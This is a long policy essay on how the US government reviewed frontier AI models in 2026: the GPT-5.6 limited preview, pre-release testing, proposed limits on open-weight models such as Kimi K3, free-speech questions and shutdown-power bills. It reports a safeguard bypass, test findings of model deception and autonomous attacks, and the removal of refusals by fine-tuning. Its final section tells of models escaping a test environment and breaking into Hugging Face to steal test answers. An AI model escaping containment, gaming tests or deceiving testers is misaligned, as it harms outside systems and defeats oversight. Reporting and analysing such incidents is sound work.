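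Sol was the more serious concern. On one test of exploiting software flaws, it was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, while using about a third as much output. Officials who had worried about Mythos therefore had strong reason to worry about Sol too. The request to OpenAI is also partial evidence against the complaint that the June order had singled out one company.

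OpenAI gave several reasons to think the danger was manageable:

- In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol had not reached "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability in its own safety rules.
- The company had spent over 700,000 hours of computing time, measured in units of one A100 chip, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.
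- Classifiers checked answers as the model wrote them. If one raised an alarm, the system could pause while a larger model read the whole conversation and decided whether to withhold the answer.

OpenAI admitted that its tests could not cover every way someone might use the model or combine it with other tools. It also expected the safeguards to block some legitimate work, and wanted to use the preview to find out how often.

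Government officials did not publish any findings when they let the launch go ahead. CAISI ran additional tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI could go ahead with the launch, and GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July. Outsiders cannot tell whether the testers found a problem that OpenAI fixed or found nothing, whereas Anthropic at least described a new filter when Fable 5 came back.

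A White House official rejected the term "green light", telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about release "rest entirely with the companies". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the limited preview as "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, "cyber defenders, and global partners who need them". OpenAI was losing sales, but security experts had also made the point about defenders when they criticized the June order.

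Policy experts objected mostly to the way officials had acted. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the administration did not know what would satisfy it. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "almost vibes-based" and blamed officials who had dismissed the risks earlier and so had not hired the specialists they now needed. Ball and Khan served presidents of different parties, which makes it harder to dismiss the complaint as partisan. None of these critics showed that GPT-5.6 was safe to release on 26 June, but their objection to the process doesn't depend on that.

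### Delay before release compared with withdrawal after it

Delaying a model's release usually does less harm than withdrawing the model later. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, it broke products that customers had built on the model. OpenAI's customers could keep using GPT-5.5 while they waited for GPT-5.6. They went without any improvements in the newer model during that time, and OpenAI lost almost two weeks of GPT-5.6 sales to most of its customers.

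But delays are also easier to prolong, because hardly anyone notices what they are missing. A bank complains at once when its software fails, but a hospital that would have found a flaw in its systems with GPT-5.6 will never know it missed the chance. The executive order limits the government's own access to 30 days but does not limit how long a model may then stay with trusted partners. Such delays matter more because models are now replaced quickly. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra only 56 days after the general launch of GPT-5.6, so a 30-day delay would have been more than half as long as GPT-5.6's time as OpenAI's newest flagship.

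Testers also have different evidence before release than after it. They can study a model with its safeguards removed, outside a crisis, while the developer can still change it easily, but they cannot see what millions of users will try. Anthropic says the US government helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, yet the bypass that led to the June order came to light within days of the launch. Pre-release review therefore reduces the need for withdrawals but does not eliminate it.

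Review before release can also come too late. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into the company Hugging Face, and Anthropic later reported three similar incidents, according to Forlini. All of these incidents happened while the companies were testing the models. The framework's secure storage and access logs might help prevent such incidents, but only once a developer has submitted a model.

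Whether OpenAI could really have refused depends on what it expected to happen next. Suppose a delay costs a company D, an export order would cost it C, and refusing the delay raises the chance of such an order by p. A company that cares only about money should accept the delay whenever

D < p × C

If a delay would cost a developer $50 million and an export order would cost it $1 billion (both figures are invented), the developer is better off accepting the delay when refusing would raise the chance of an order by more than 5 percentage points. Officials did not have to threaten anyone, because every developer already knew from the June order, two weeks earlier, that such an order was possible.

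No public evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI with export controls. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, says the company certainly took note of what had happened to Anthropic. This is an inference, but OpenAI's own explanation supports it. OpenAI wrote that it agreed because a limited preview was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which suggests it expected that refusing would delay the general launch even more. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) writes that Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls the arrangement a system of soft compliance. Ji thinks a company has no real room to refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk.

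### Voluntary review, published rules or required approval

Almost everyone in this dispute accepts the government testing models, but they disagree about what should happen if a company refuses or if the testers find something they don't like.

Supporters of voluntary review want CAISI to keep running it. In May, Ball and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed that laboratories share models with important new abilities a few weeks before release, so that the government could identify threats and prepare. The James Madison Institute, which reports their proposal, likes it because it needs no new law. The institute warns that any official checkpoint "will inevitably become a tool of political power". This worry is serious, but it applies to informal pressure too. An administration that wants to punish a company can delay its model by request as easily as by licence, and the company then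 has no published rule to cite. Ball, who favours voluntary testing, criticised the administration's version of it in June.

Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants Congress to write the rules. He accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Under his proposal, the government would have to disclose any restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress could perhaps overrule it. As an example of how officials could abuse secrecy, he imagines them naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. He gives no evidence that anyone has planned this, but voters might not find out if it happened under an unpublished system.

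Five Democratic senators similarly asked for a public framework in law in their August letter about the June order. House members of both parties back the FRONTIER Act, a bill co-sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan. Conner regards it as an early attempt at such a framework. The usual reply is that Congress is too slow. A law that fixed a technical threshold in 2026 could be useless by 2027. That is a good reason to let an agency update the threshold, but the right to an explanation and an appeal would not become outdated in the same way.

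Anthropic wants more than disclosure, and had already called in June for mandatory testing and a government power to block unsafe releases. According to Gao, Amodei argues that AI may change beyond recognition in the years Congress takes to legislate. The main argument for required approval is that the developer who most needs to be stopped can decline voluntary testing. Critics reply that required approval gives officials a veto over a whole industry and favours companies that can afford to comply. Anthropic is one of those companies, but it also suffered most from a veto without rules, so its position is not simply self-serving.

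Other companies want less. Chris Lehane of OpenAI wants states such as California, New York and Illinois to pass similar laws, which Congress could then adopt as a national standard in place of the state rules. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong. Google's Kent Walker proposes an independent body, supported by industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits. That might solve the shortage of government specialists that Khan described, but the body would depend on the companies whose models it checked.

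Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the administration seemed "destined" to produce something more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Conner, who wants much more regulation than Thierer, also considers Trump's system larger than Biden's. They agree that the current arrangement imposes the burdens of licensing without its protections, which is the strongest argument for published rules. With published rules, a company would know the test, the deadline and the appeal process, so it could plan a launch even if it disliked all of them.

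### Giving defenders the model first

Staged access means a developer releases a model to vetted defenders before the public, so that the defenders have a head start on repairs. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, and Trump's order adopts the idea through its trusted partners. Trump also told the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to help organisations such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get access to covered models where appropriate. These organisations are easy targets and seldom have many security staff.

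The benefit of early access depends more on how many flaws are repaired than on how many are found. Suppose a software team can repair four flaws a day. It would repair 52 in a 13-day preview and 120 in a 30-day preview, even if the model found a thousand on the first morning. The remaining flaws would still be there when the public got the model. Early access therefore most helps teams with the staff to use it, and the small hospitals mentioned in Trump's order will mostly depend on their suppliers to make and distribute repairs. The order provides for a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs. If it works, it may help these hospitals more than early access to a model would.

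Choosing the defenders is harder. The GPT-5.6 preview had about 20 partners, which left out nearly everyone who maintains widely used software. A longer list would help more of them but also make leaks more likely. According to Axios, it was still unclear in August who would count as a trusted partner under the framework, or whether foreign governments could qualify. Much of the software that American companies run comes from maintainers in other countries, so a list limited to Americans would leave flaws in American systems too.

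Developers can also stage access by ability instead of by date. OpenAI says it is working on access that depends on how risky the customer, user or task is, so that a verified security team could do work that the filters block for everyone else. This avoids giving attackers and defenders full access at the same time. But it makes the vetting permanent, and researchers who cannot prove who they are or whom they work for may never get full access.

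### What government testers can find out

Government testers are well placed to compare models. For example, they could have several models attack the same simulated company network with the safeguards switched off. If a new model takes over the network without human help and an older one never does, the testers have evidence of the new model's abilities that doesn't depend on the developer's claims.

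They can also discover behaviour nobody asked for. Shortly before the White House meeting in August, the UK AI Security Institute warned that leading models had shown unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks in its tests, according to Gao. Officials need to know this before a launch, even though tests cannot show how often a model would behave that way in ordinary use.

A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, because a model that cannot take over a network alone may still help a skilled person do it. OpenAI wrote in June that GPT-5.6 Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks.

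The imagined network test would also show much less about the risk from a model sold to the public. With the safeguards off, testers measure what the model can do rather than what a customer could get it to do. If nobody defends the simulated network, the test may be too easy, because a real company might notice an intruder and stop the attack. The test also leaves out the flaws that defenders would repair with the same model.

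Even with a perfect test, officials would still have to decide whether a model that can take over a well-protected network may be sold to the public with good filters, or only to vetted customers. Trump's order provides for a threshold for which models are covered, but it sets no standard for which of them are safe to release.

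## Restrictions on open-weight models, which cannot be recalled

A government that misjudges a hosted model can correct the mistake, as the Commerce Department did when it let Fable 5 return. With an open-weight model, it has to make the right decision before release, because officials cannot take the weights back from an attacker who has a copy. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI prepared to publish a model almost as good as the best American ones, and the Trump administration considered restrictions on Chinese open models. The administration then left open models out of its review process and had not banned them by December.

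### Why publishing weights is final

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, gives an example of how weights can spread without a download site. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to each other, so there is no central server to shut down.

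Most safeguards are also lost when a model's weights are released. The developer's filters run on its own servers, so they don't apply to downloaded copies. A user can remove the model's refusals by training it a little further on examples in which it complies, then share the altered copy. This training takes much less skill and computing power than training a new model. If the developer later publishes a corrected version, users don't have to install it.

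A rough formula shows why this matters to a government deciding whether to wait:

expected harm = chance that the model is dangerous × harm per month × months that attackers can use it

The case for restricting an open-weight model depends heavily on how soon attackers could get a substitute. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would do $100 million of damage a month (both figures are invented). The expected harm is $5 million if a company hosts the model and withdraws it after one month, but $120 million if the model is open-weight and stays useful to attackers for two years. If somebody else will publish an equally capable model in three months, however, blocking this one prevents only three months of harm, or $15 million.

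### The NTIA report of July 2024

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open weights. NTIA, the Commerce agency that took on the job, asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and held two public events. In July it recommended that the government monitor the risks and not restrict open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

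Some commenters stressed how much industry already depends on openness. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), from a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, cited a review that found open-source code in 96 percent of the code bases it examined. This is good evidence that shared software is useful, but it is little help in judging the danger of a model that can attack software.

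Commenters generally agreed that NTIA should judge open models by their marginal risk. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risks from closed models, from other technologies such as search engines, and from open models that people could already download. It included the last condition because nobody can recall released weights, so restricting a model achieves little if people can already download an equivalent one. NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

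The evidence in 2024 was thin by this standard. NTIA wrote that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear.

NTIA also saw a flaw in its own approach. Researchers mostly test models that are already public, so they may prove that a model is too dangerous to release only after its release. NTIA therefore recommended watching the leading closed models, because open ones were likely to gain the same abilities within months or years. It said officials should measure that lag, set thresholds in advance and be ready to restrict access when a model crossed them. This advice was sensible, but it works only if the lag is long enough for officials to act and they have power over whoever publishes the next model.

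NTIA wrote in the report that it had based its findings in large part on the comments and events, which is direct evidence that outside experts influenced officials. The report does not show which comments changed anyone's mind. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, though government testing of models continued.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), K3 cost roughly 40 percent less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and ranked above it in Arena's text ranking, which is based on users' votes between anonymous answers. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 did not match the best closed models overall. It first offered K3 only as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights on 27 July.

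Government testers evaluated K3 during those eleven days. On 23 July, CAISI (the Commerce Department's testing group) and the UK AI Security Institute published a joint evaluation, which found K3 significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The evaluation was close to the monitoring NTIA had recommended. But if the result had been alarming, neither government could have ordered a company in Beijing to keep its weights private.

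Parts of the Trump administration had wanted restrictions for some time. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials considered four measures in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist.
- The NSA and the National Cyber Director's office could publish a warning about them.
- An executive order could let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
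- Commerce could use its powers over supply chains, for which it drafted rules.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all of these. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and K3 revived the idea. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report that the president's chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries debated sanctions, a blacklist, and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models.

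Officials also accused Moonshot of theft. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, said it had copied Anthropic's Fable through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table" for such conduct. The timing gives some reason to doubt the accusation, because Fable 5 had been open to the public for only about 18 days before K3 came out, three in June and fifteen in July. Moonshot might still have used Fable 5 late in training, or older Claude models, but officials did not publish evidence of either.

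### The letter of 24 July

Nvidia and Microsoft led the public reply, a three-page letter to policymakers. Nvidia's first-day version, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Palantir, Dell, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, the security company CrowdStrike and the investor Andreessen Horowitz. The next day, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32, including OpenAI. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* put the total at 77 by 27 July. Microsoft stopped adding names after more than 270 organisations had signed.

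Companies that joined in the August version of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) include Google, Amazon, SpaceX and the security companies Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Snyk. Corridor and Socket, whose executives had signed the June letter about Fable 5, also joined. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

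Individuals signed the June letter, whereas companies and organisations signed this one. Most of these signatories profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out computers to run them on, and many startups build products on them because they are cheap. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power. The letter is good evidence of what these companies wanted, but it adds little independent expert opinion.

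OpenAI's signature is especially hard to interpret. Shortly before the letter, an OpenAI executive had warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. OpenAI told the Times that open and closed models both have a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework.

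The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued against prohibition, saying that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that outsiders can examine an open model for faults that a company might miss or hide in a closed one. They added that relying on a few closed models for everything would make each a single point of failure.

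Law-abiding users benefit when nobody can recall a model's weights, as the June order illustrates. A company running an open model on its own machines would have kept working on the night Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

The letter contains several requests:

- Give startups and researchers more access to computing power.
- Invest in shared datasets, tools and methods of evaluation.
- Avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.
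- Treat distillation as a normal technique, and deal with unlawful copying through targeted legal and commercial measures.

The weakest part of the signatories' position is the call for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That test is reasonable for a hosted model, which a company can withdraw once the harm appears. If officials wait for a demonstrated harm from an open model, they will be too late to prevent the next one. The signatories also did not discuss biological weapons, where a single mistake could do the most harm, or mention China, although Chinese models had started the dispute.

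### How independent researchers argued

*Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) made a similar case five weeks before the companies' letter. Nathan Lambert is an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, and Kevin Xu writes the newsletter Interconnected. They were independent of the big companies, though Lambert's Interconnects AI later signed the letter.

They argued that open models are the only check on the growing power of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that many American startups depend on them. They spoke about China much more directly than the companies did, saying that Chinese laboratories lead because the United States has invested too little in open models. They added that restricting open models at home would weaken American developers and push other countries towards Chinese models. A company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines sends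 no data to China, which addresses a common worry, but the model could still have hidden faults.

They conceded less about risk than the companies did. They wrote that open models that might reach the frontier were "worth monitoring", but thought that openness mostly makes models safer because more people can find and fix problems. They quoted the programmers' saying that with enough eyeballs all bugs are shallow. The comparison works only in part, because programmers can find mistakes by reading source code, but nobody can read a model's trillions of numbers that way. Open-source projects also fix bugs by sending out updates that most users want, whereas a criminal will keep a version that doesn't refuse requests.

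Their economic argument doesn't depend on this comparison. But they wrote before K3 came out, when it was easier to treat an open model at the frontier as something to watch for later.

### The case for limits

Misuse of open models is hard to detect. When someone uses a hosted model to prepare an attack, the company may notice a pattern in the requests, close the account and warn the police. When the same person runs an open model at home, no company sees the requests. There have therefore probably been more attacks with open models than are known, and the lack of reported harm is weaker evidence of safety for open models than for hosted ones.

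Open models are also catching up. DW reports that China, once up to five years behind the United States, is now just a few months behind, and the signatories of the June letter had also put Chinese open models only months behind. The research group Epoch AI published its estimate, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, on 16 October 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to compare open models with the best closed ones available to the public. He found that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

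The two estimates are compatible because Epoch AI measured hacking and Raschka measured general ability. In the joint American and British test, K3 was also weaker at hacking than its general scores would suggest. But even the longer estimate, six to seven months, is worrying. Counting back from mid-October gives mid-March to mid-April, and in April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release. This suggests that keeping a dangerous model closed gives defenders months rather than years, though it does not prove that any open model could do what Mythos Preview did. At four repairs a day, a software team would fix about 360 flaws in three months and 720 in six.

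Defenders can at least repair software within that time, but biology may be harder. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, chief executive Dario Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence such as a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. If so, giving everyone the same model would favour the attacker. NTIA pointed out in 2024 that information may not be the main obstacle, since a weapon maker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. That still holds to some extent, but a model that guides someone through laboratory work could lower the skill barrier too.

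These arguments support restricting dangerous open models wherever they come from, but they give less support to a ban by one country. If the best Chinese open model is about three months ahead of the best American one, stopping American developers from publishing weights would take almost no capability away from attackers. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that limits may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers.

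### Anthropic's position and Masnick's criticism

Amodei published his statement on 27 July, after people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban" and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. Such a government might never release its model, so a ban on open weights would not help. His second fear is misuse by criminals. He thinks forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about this, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

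He also proposed that the United States stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, act against smuggling, and deter industrial-scale distillation. He called for mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He rejected the signatories' claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted testing to settle the question. He also mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, which might make open models safer.

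In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Mike Masnick (2026), who runs the technology site Techdirt, says of open-weight models that Anthropic wants to ban "everything that makes them good". He regards distillation as a form of learning, much as AI companies learned from other people's writing. He considers it hypocritical for Anthropic, which paid a large settlement over pirated books, to call this theft. He also argues that cheap open models may become the standard base for new software, as Linux did on the internet, so restrictions would ensure that the world builds on foreign ones.

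Masnick's comparison with books shows that Anthropic has been inconsistent, but it doesn't rebut Amodei's security argument, because distillation may be fair and still bring a rival state's models closer to the frontier.

Amodei's distinction between testing and a ban is less clear when testing is mandatory, because he did not say what should happen to a model that fails. If the developer may publish it anyway, the test protects nobody. If not, the test works as a ban on that model. Mandatory testing would also be stricter for open models in practice, because a closed-model company can respond to a bad result by adding filters and an open-model developer cannot. This difference comes from the nature of open weights and does not show bad faith, but it would help Amodei's company, which has never released an open model and was preparing to sell shares.

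Amodei admitted that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible because biological weapons threaten China too. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests testing all models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and admitting to the market only those that pass. One country could start this plan alone, and it would give Chinese developers who want American customers a reason to cooperate. It would not stop someone from downloading a failed model from abroad.

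### What a ban could reach

*Where the Weight Lies* (2026), by Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma, examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on which of several measures a government means by a ban.

| Measure | Whom it would reach | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Removing weights from US download sites and blocking foreign ones | Casual users | People with a copy, a file-sharing program or a way around the block |
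| Forbidding US cloud companies to host the model | Businesses that rent computers | Users with their own hardware or a foreign cloud |
| Putting the developer on the Entity List | Suppliers of US technology to the developer | People who download its weights for free |
| Barring the model from government purchases | Federal agencies and their contractors | Everyone else |
| Limiting chips and rented computing power | Developers training future models | Users of models already published |

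Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are a good chokepoint, unlike weight files, because they are physical objects that few companies make. Export rules also don't stop American users from bringing in the weights of Chinese models like K3, as they are now doing, because the rules limit only what leaves the United States.

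The effect of a cloud ban would depend heavily on the model's size, because larger models need more memory. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits (half a byte) each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, which requires a rack of expensive chips. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters, which take up about 13.5 gigabytes at four bits each and fit on a good gaming graphics card. A cloud ban could therefore keep K3 from most small users for a while, but it would hardly affect Qwen. As smaller models improve, the ban would restrict fewer of the capabilities that matter.

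Commerce has banned foreign software before, using its supply chain powers in 2024 to stop US sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. That software depended on updates from Kaspersky, so it became useless once the company was cut off. But an open model keeps working without its developer, so Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* says downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

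A ban would also need to define which models it covers. Anyone can retrain a Chinese model, merge it with another one and rename it, so a rule limited to the original file would be easy to avoid. Extending the rule to everything derived from that file would force companies to prove where their models came from. The government could require its suppliers to keep records of this, but an anonymous developer would have no reason to.

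### Whether licensing weights would restrict speech

Someone who needs a government licence to publish weights may argue that the First Amendment forbids the licence requirement. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections either way.

The argument for treating model weights as speech starts from the Junger ruling on encryption, which protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers also publish and study weights, and a licence requirement would stop them before they could publish. The argument against is that people can read source code but not a weight file, which has an effect only when a computer runs it. The government's earlier reply that it was regulating what software does is therefore stronger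 for weights than for source code. Even if a court accepted weights as speech, it might uphold a narrow restriction with a strong security reason, since the Junger ruling did not strike down the encryption controls.

Bans on foreign weights also raise the question of whether Americans have a right to receive them. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected people's right to receive communist publications by mail without having to request them. But in 2025 it upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the US market, so security concerns about foreign ties can outweigh free-speech claims. Rules on government purchases or chips avoid most of the problem, because they don't stop anyone from publishing.

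In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that under a licensing system for speech, the censor must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and allow a prompt decision by a court. Vagle's advice to include these kinds of protections looks sound even if weights turn out not to be speech. A developer would get a deadline and a way to appeal, which Anthropic did not have in June, and the government could still stop a model if it had good evidence. The main difficulty would be secret evidence, such as a test showing that a model can help make a weapon, which a judge might have to examine in private.

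### What the government had decided by December

The voluntary review framework of August 2026 covers only closed models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after their release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that open models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply.

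This leaves a gap where review would matter most, because officials examine the models that a company could later withdraw and skip the ones that nobody could. One defence follows NTIA's 2024 reasoning that American open models trail closed ones, so reviewing the closed ones shows officials what is coming. That works while the lag lasts, but reviewing closed models tells officials little about a particular open model and gives them no say over Chinese ones. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for K3 or Qwen.

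The administration did not make open models a stated priority either. Its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security omits them, as Stan (2026) notes in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. By mid-October it had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced US chips. Overseas data centres serving companies in China and several other countries must now identify their end users, Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The rule may slow the training of future Chinese models, but people can still download the existing ones.

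Members of Congress went further. Zhou describes a House bill of 1 October, the China FIREWALL Act, that would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies or models substantially derived from them. Neither bill was law when Zhou wrote. Both concern government purchases, which officials can control much more easily than private downloads.

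The best evidence that industry influenced the administration is the New York Times report, which cited more than half a dozen current and former officials and industry figures. It said the administration changed course after an outcry from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive, which the letter's signatories also wanted. But company executives had been making the same arguments in private messages and calls, so the letter's own effect is hard to isolate.

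Several facts suggest other causes. *White House Official* (2025), in Export Compliance Daily, reports that Kratsios had already opposed restrictions in August 2025. Officials had also stopped similar plans that year. A White House memorandum of 23 April distinguished legitimate distillation from theft three months before the letter did, so the companies were following the administration on that point. Trade with China also mattered. According to The Decoder, industry officials expected no hard measures before President Xi Jinping's planned visit in September. Anthropic also strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and David Sacks, the outside White House adviser, suggested that such steps reduced the need for government action.

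Lambert and Xu had also asked for support for American open models instead of a ban, but there is no public evidence that officials read their article. The framework's clause on open models is the closest match to what the companies requested. Officials finished the framework ten days after the letter and have kept it secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the clause was in the draft before the letter.

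## Proposals for a legal power to shut down or slow advanced AI

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an export law to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, because Congress had never given officials a specific power to shut down a dangerous AI model. California's legislature had passed a bill in 2024 requiring developers to be able to shut down their models, but the governor vetoed it. In July 2026, two members of Congress proposed a federal shutdown power. Five days later, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help prepare ways of slowing AI development. The proposals differ mainly in whether they would take effect after a model causes trouble, before its release, or while a company is still building it.

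### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the weights from theft and be able to promptly stop the training and every copy of the model it controlled, including modified ones. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It gave no official the power to order a shutdown, though the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

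Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, supported the bill. In an August 2024 letter with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, they called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Over 100 employees of leading AI companies later backed it.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the "kill switch" would discourage people from building on open models, since someone might turn off the software they depended on. By then Wiener had limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer still controlled, so this objection better suited an earlier draft. She had a stronger objection that developers could be liable for what strangers did with a modified model. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, wanted to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology itself. He compared AI to an electric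 motor, which can drive a blender or a guided bomb. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered the feared catastrophes speculative and thought the bill would damage open research.

All three had interests in the outcome. Li had co-founded an AI startup, Ng invested in such companies, and LeCun's employer released open-weight models. Ng's comparison to a motor suits an open-weight model better than a hosted one, because a motor's maker cannot switch it off remotely.

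Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a rule based on size could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings. He did not cite the shutdown requirement as a reason for the veto. He then named Li, who had opposed the bill, as one of the academics who would advise him on an alternative.

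Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law a year later. It kept the whistleblower protections, the duty to report serious incidents to the state, and the requirement for written safety plans, which large developers now have to publish. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the yearly outside audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. California could therefore learn that a model was dangerous but have no specific power to stop it.

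Some provisions that SB 53 dropped have since returned. According to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, Illinois passed the first law requiring outside safety auditors in 2026. The emergency shutdown powers in California's November 2026 plan go further than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, because that bill would have left the developer in control of the shutdown.

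### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which runs the main download site for open-weight models. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype in a closed environment, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The models escaped the environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test.

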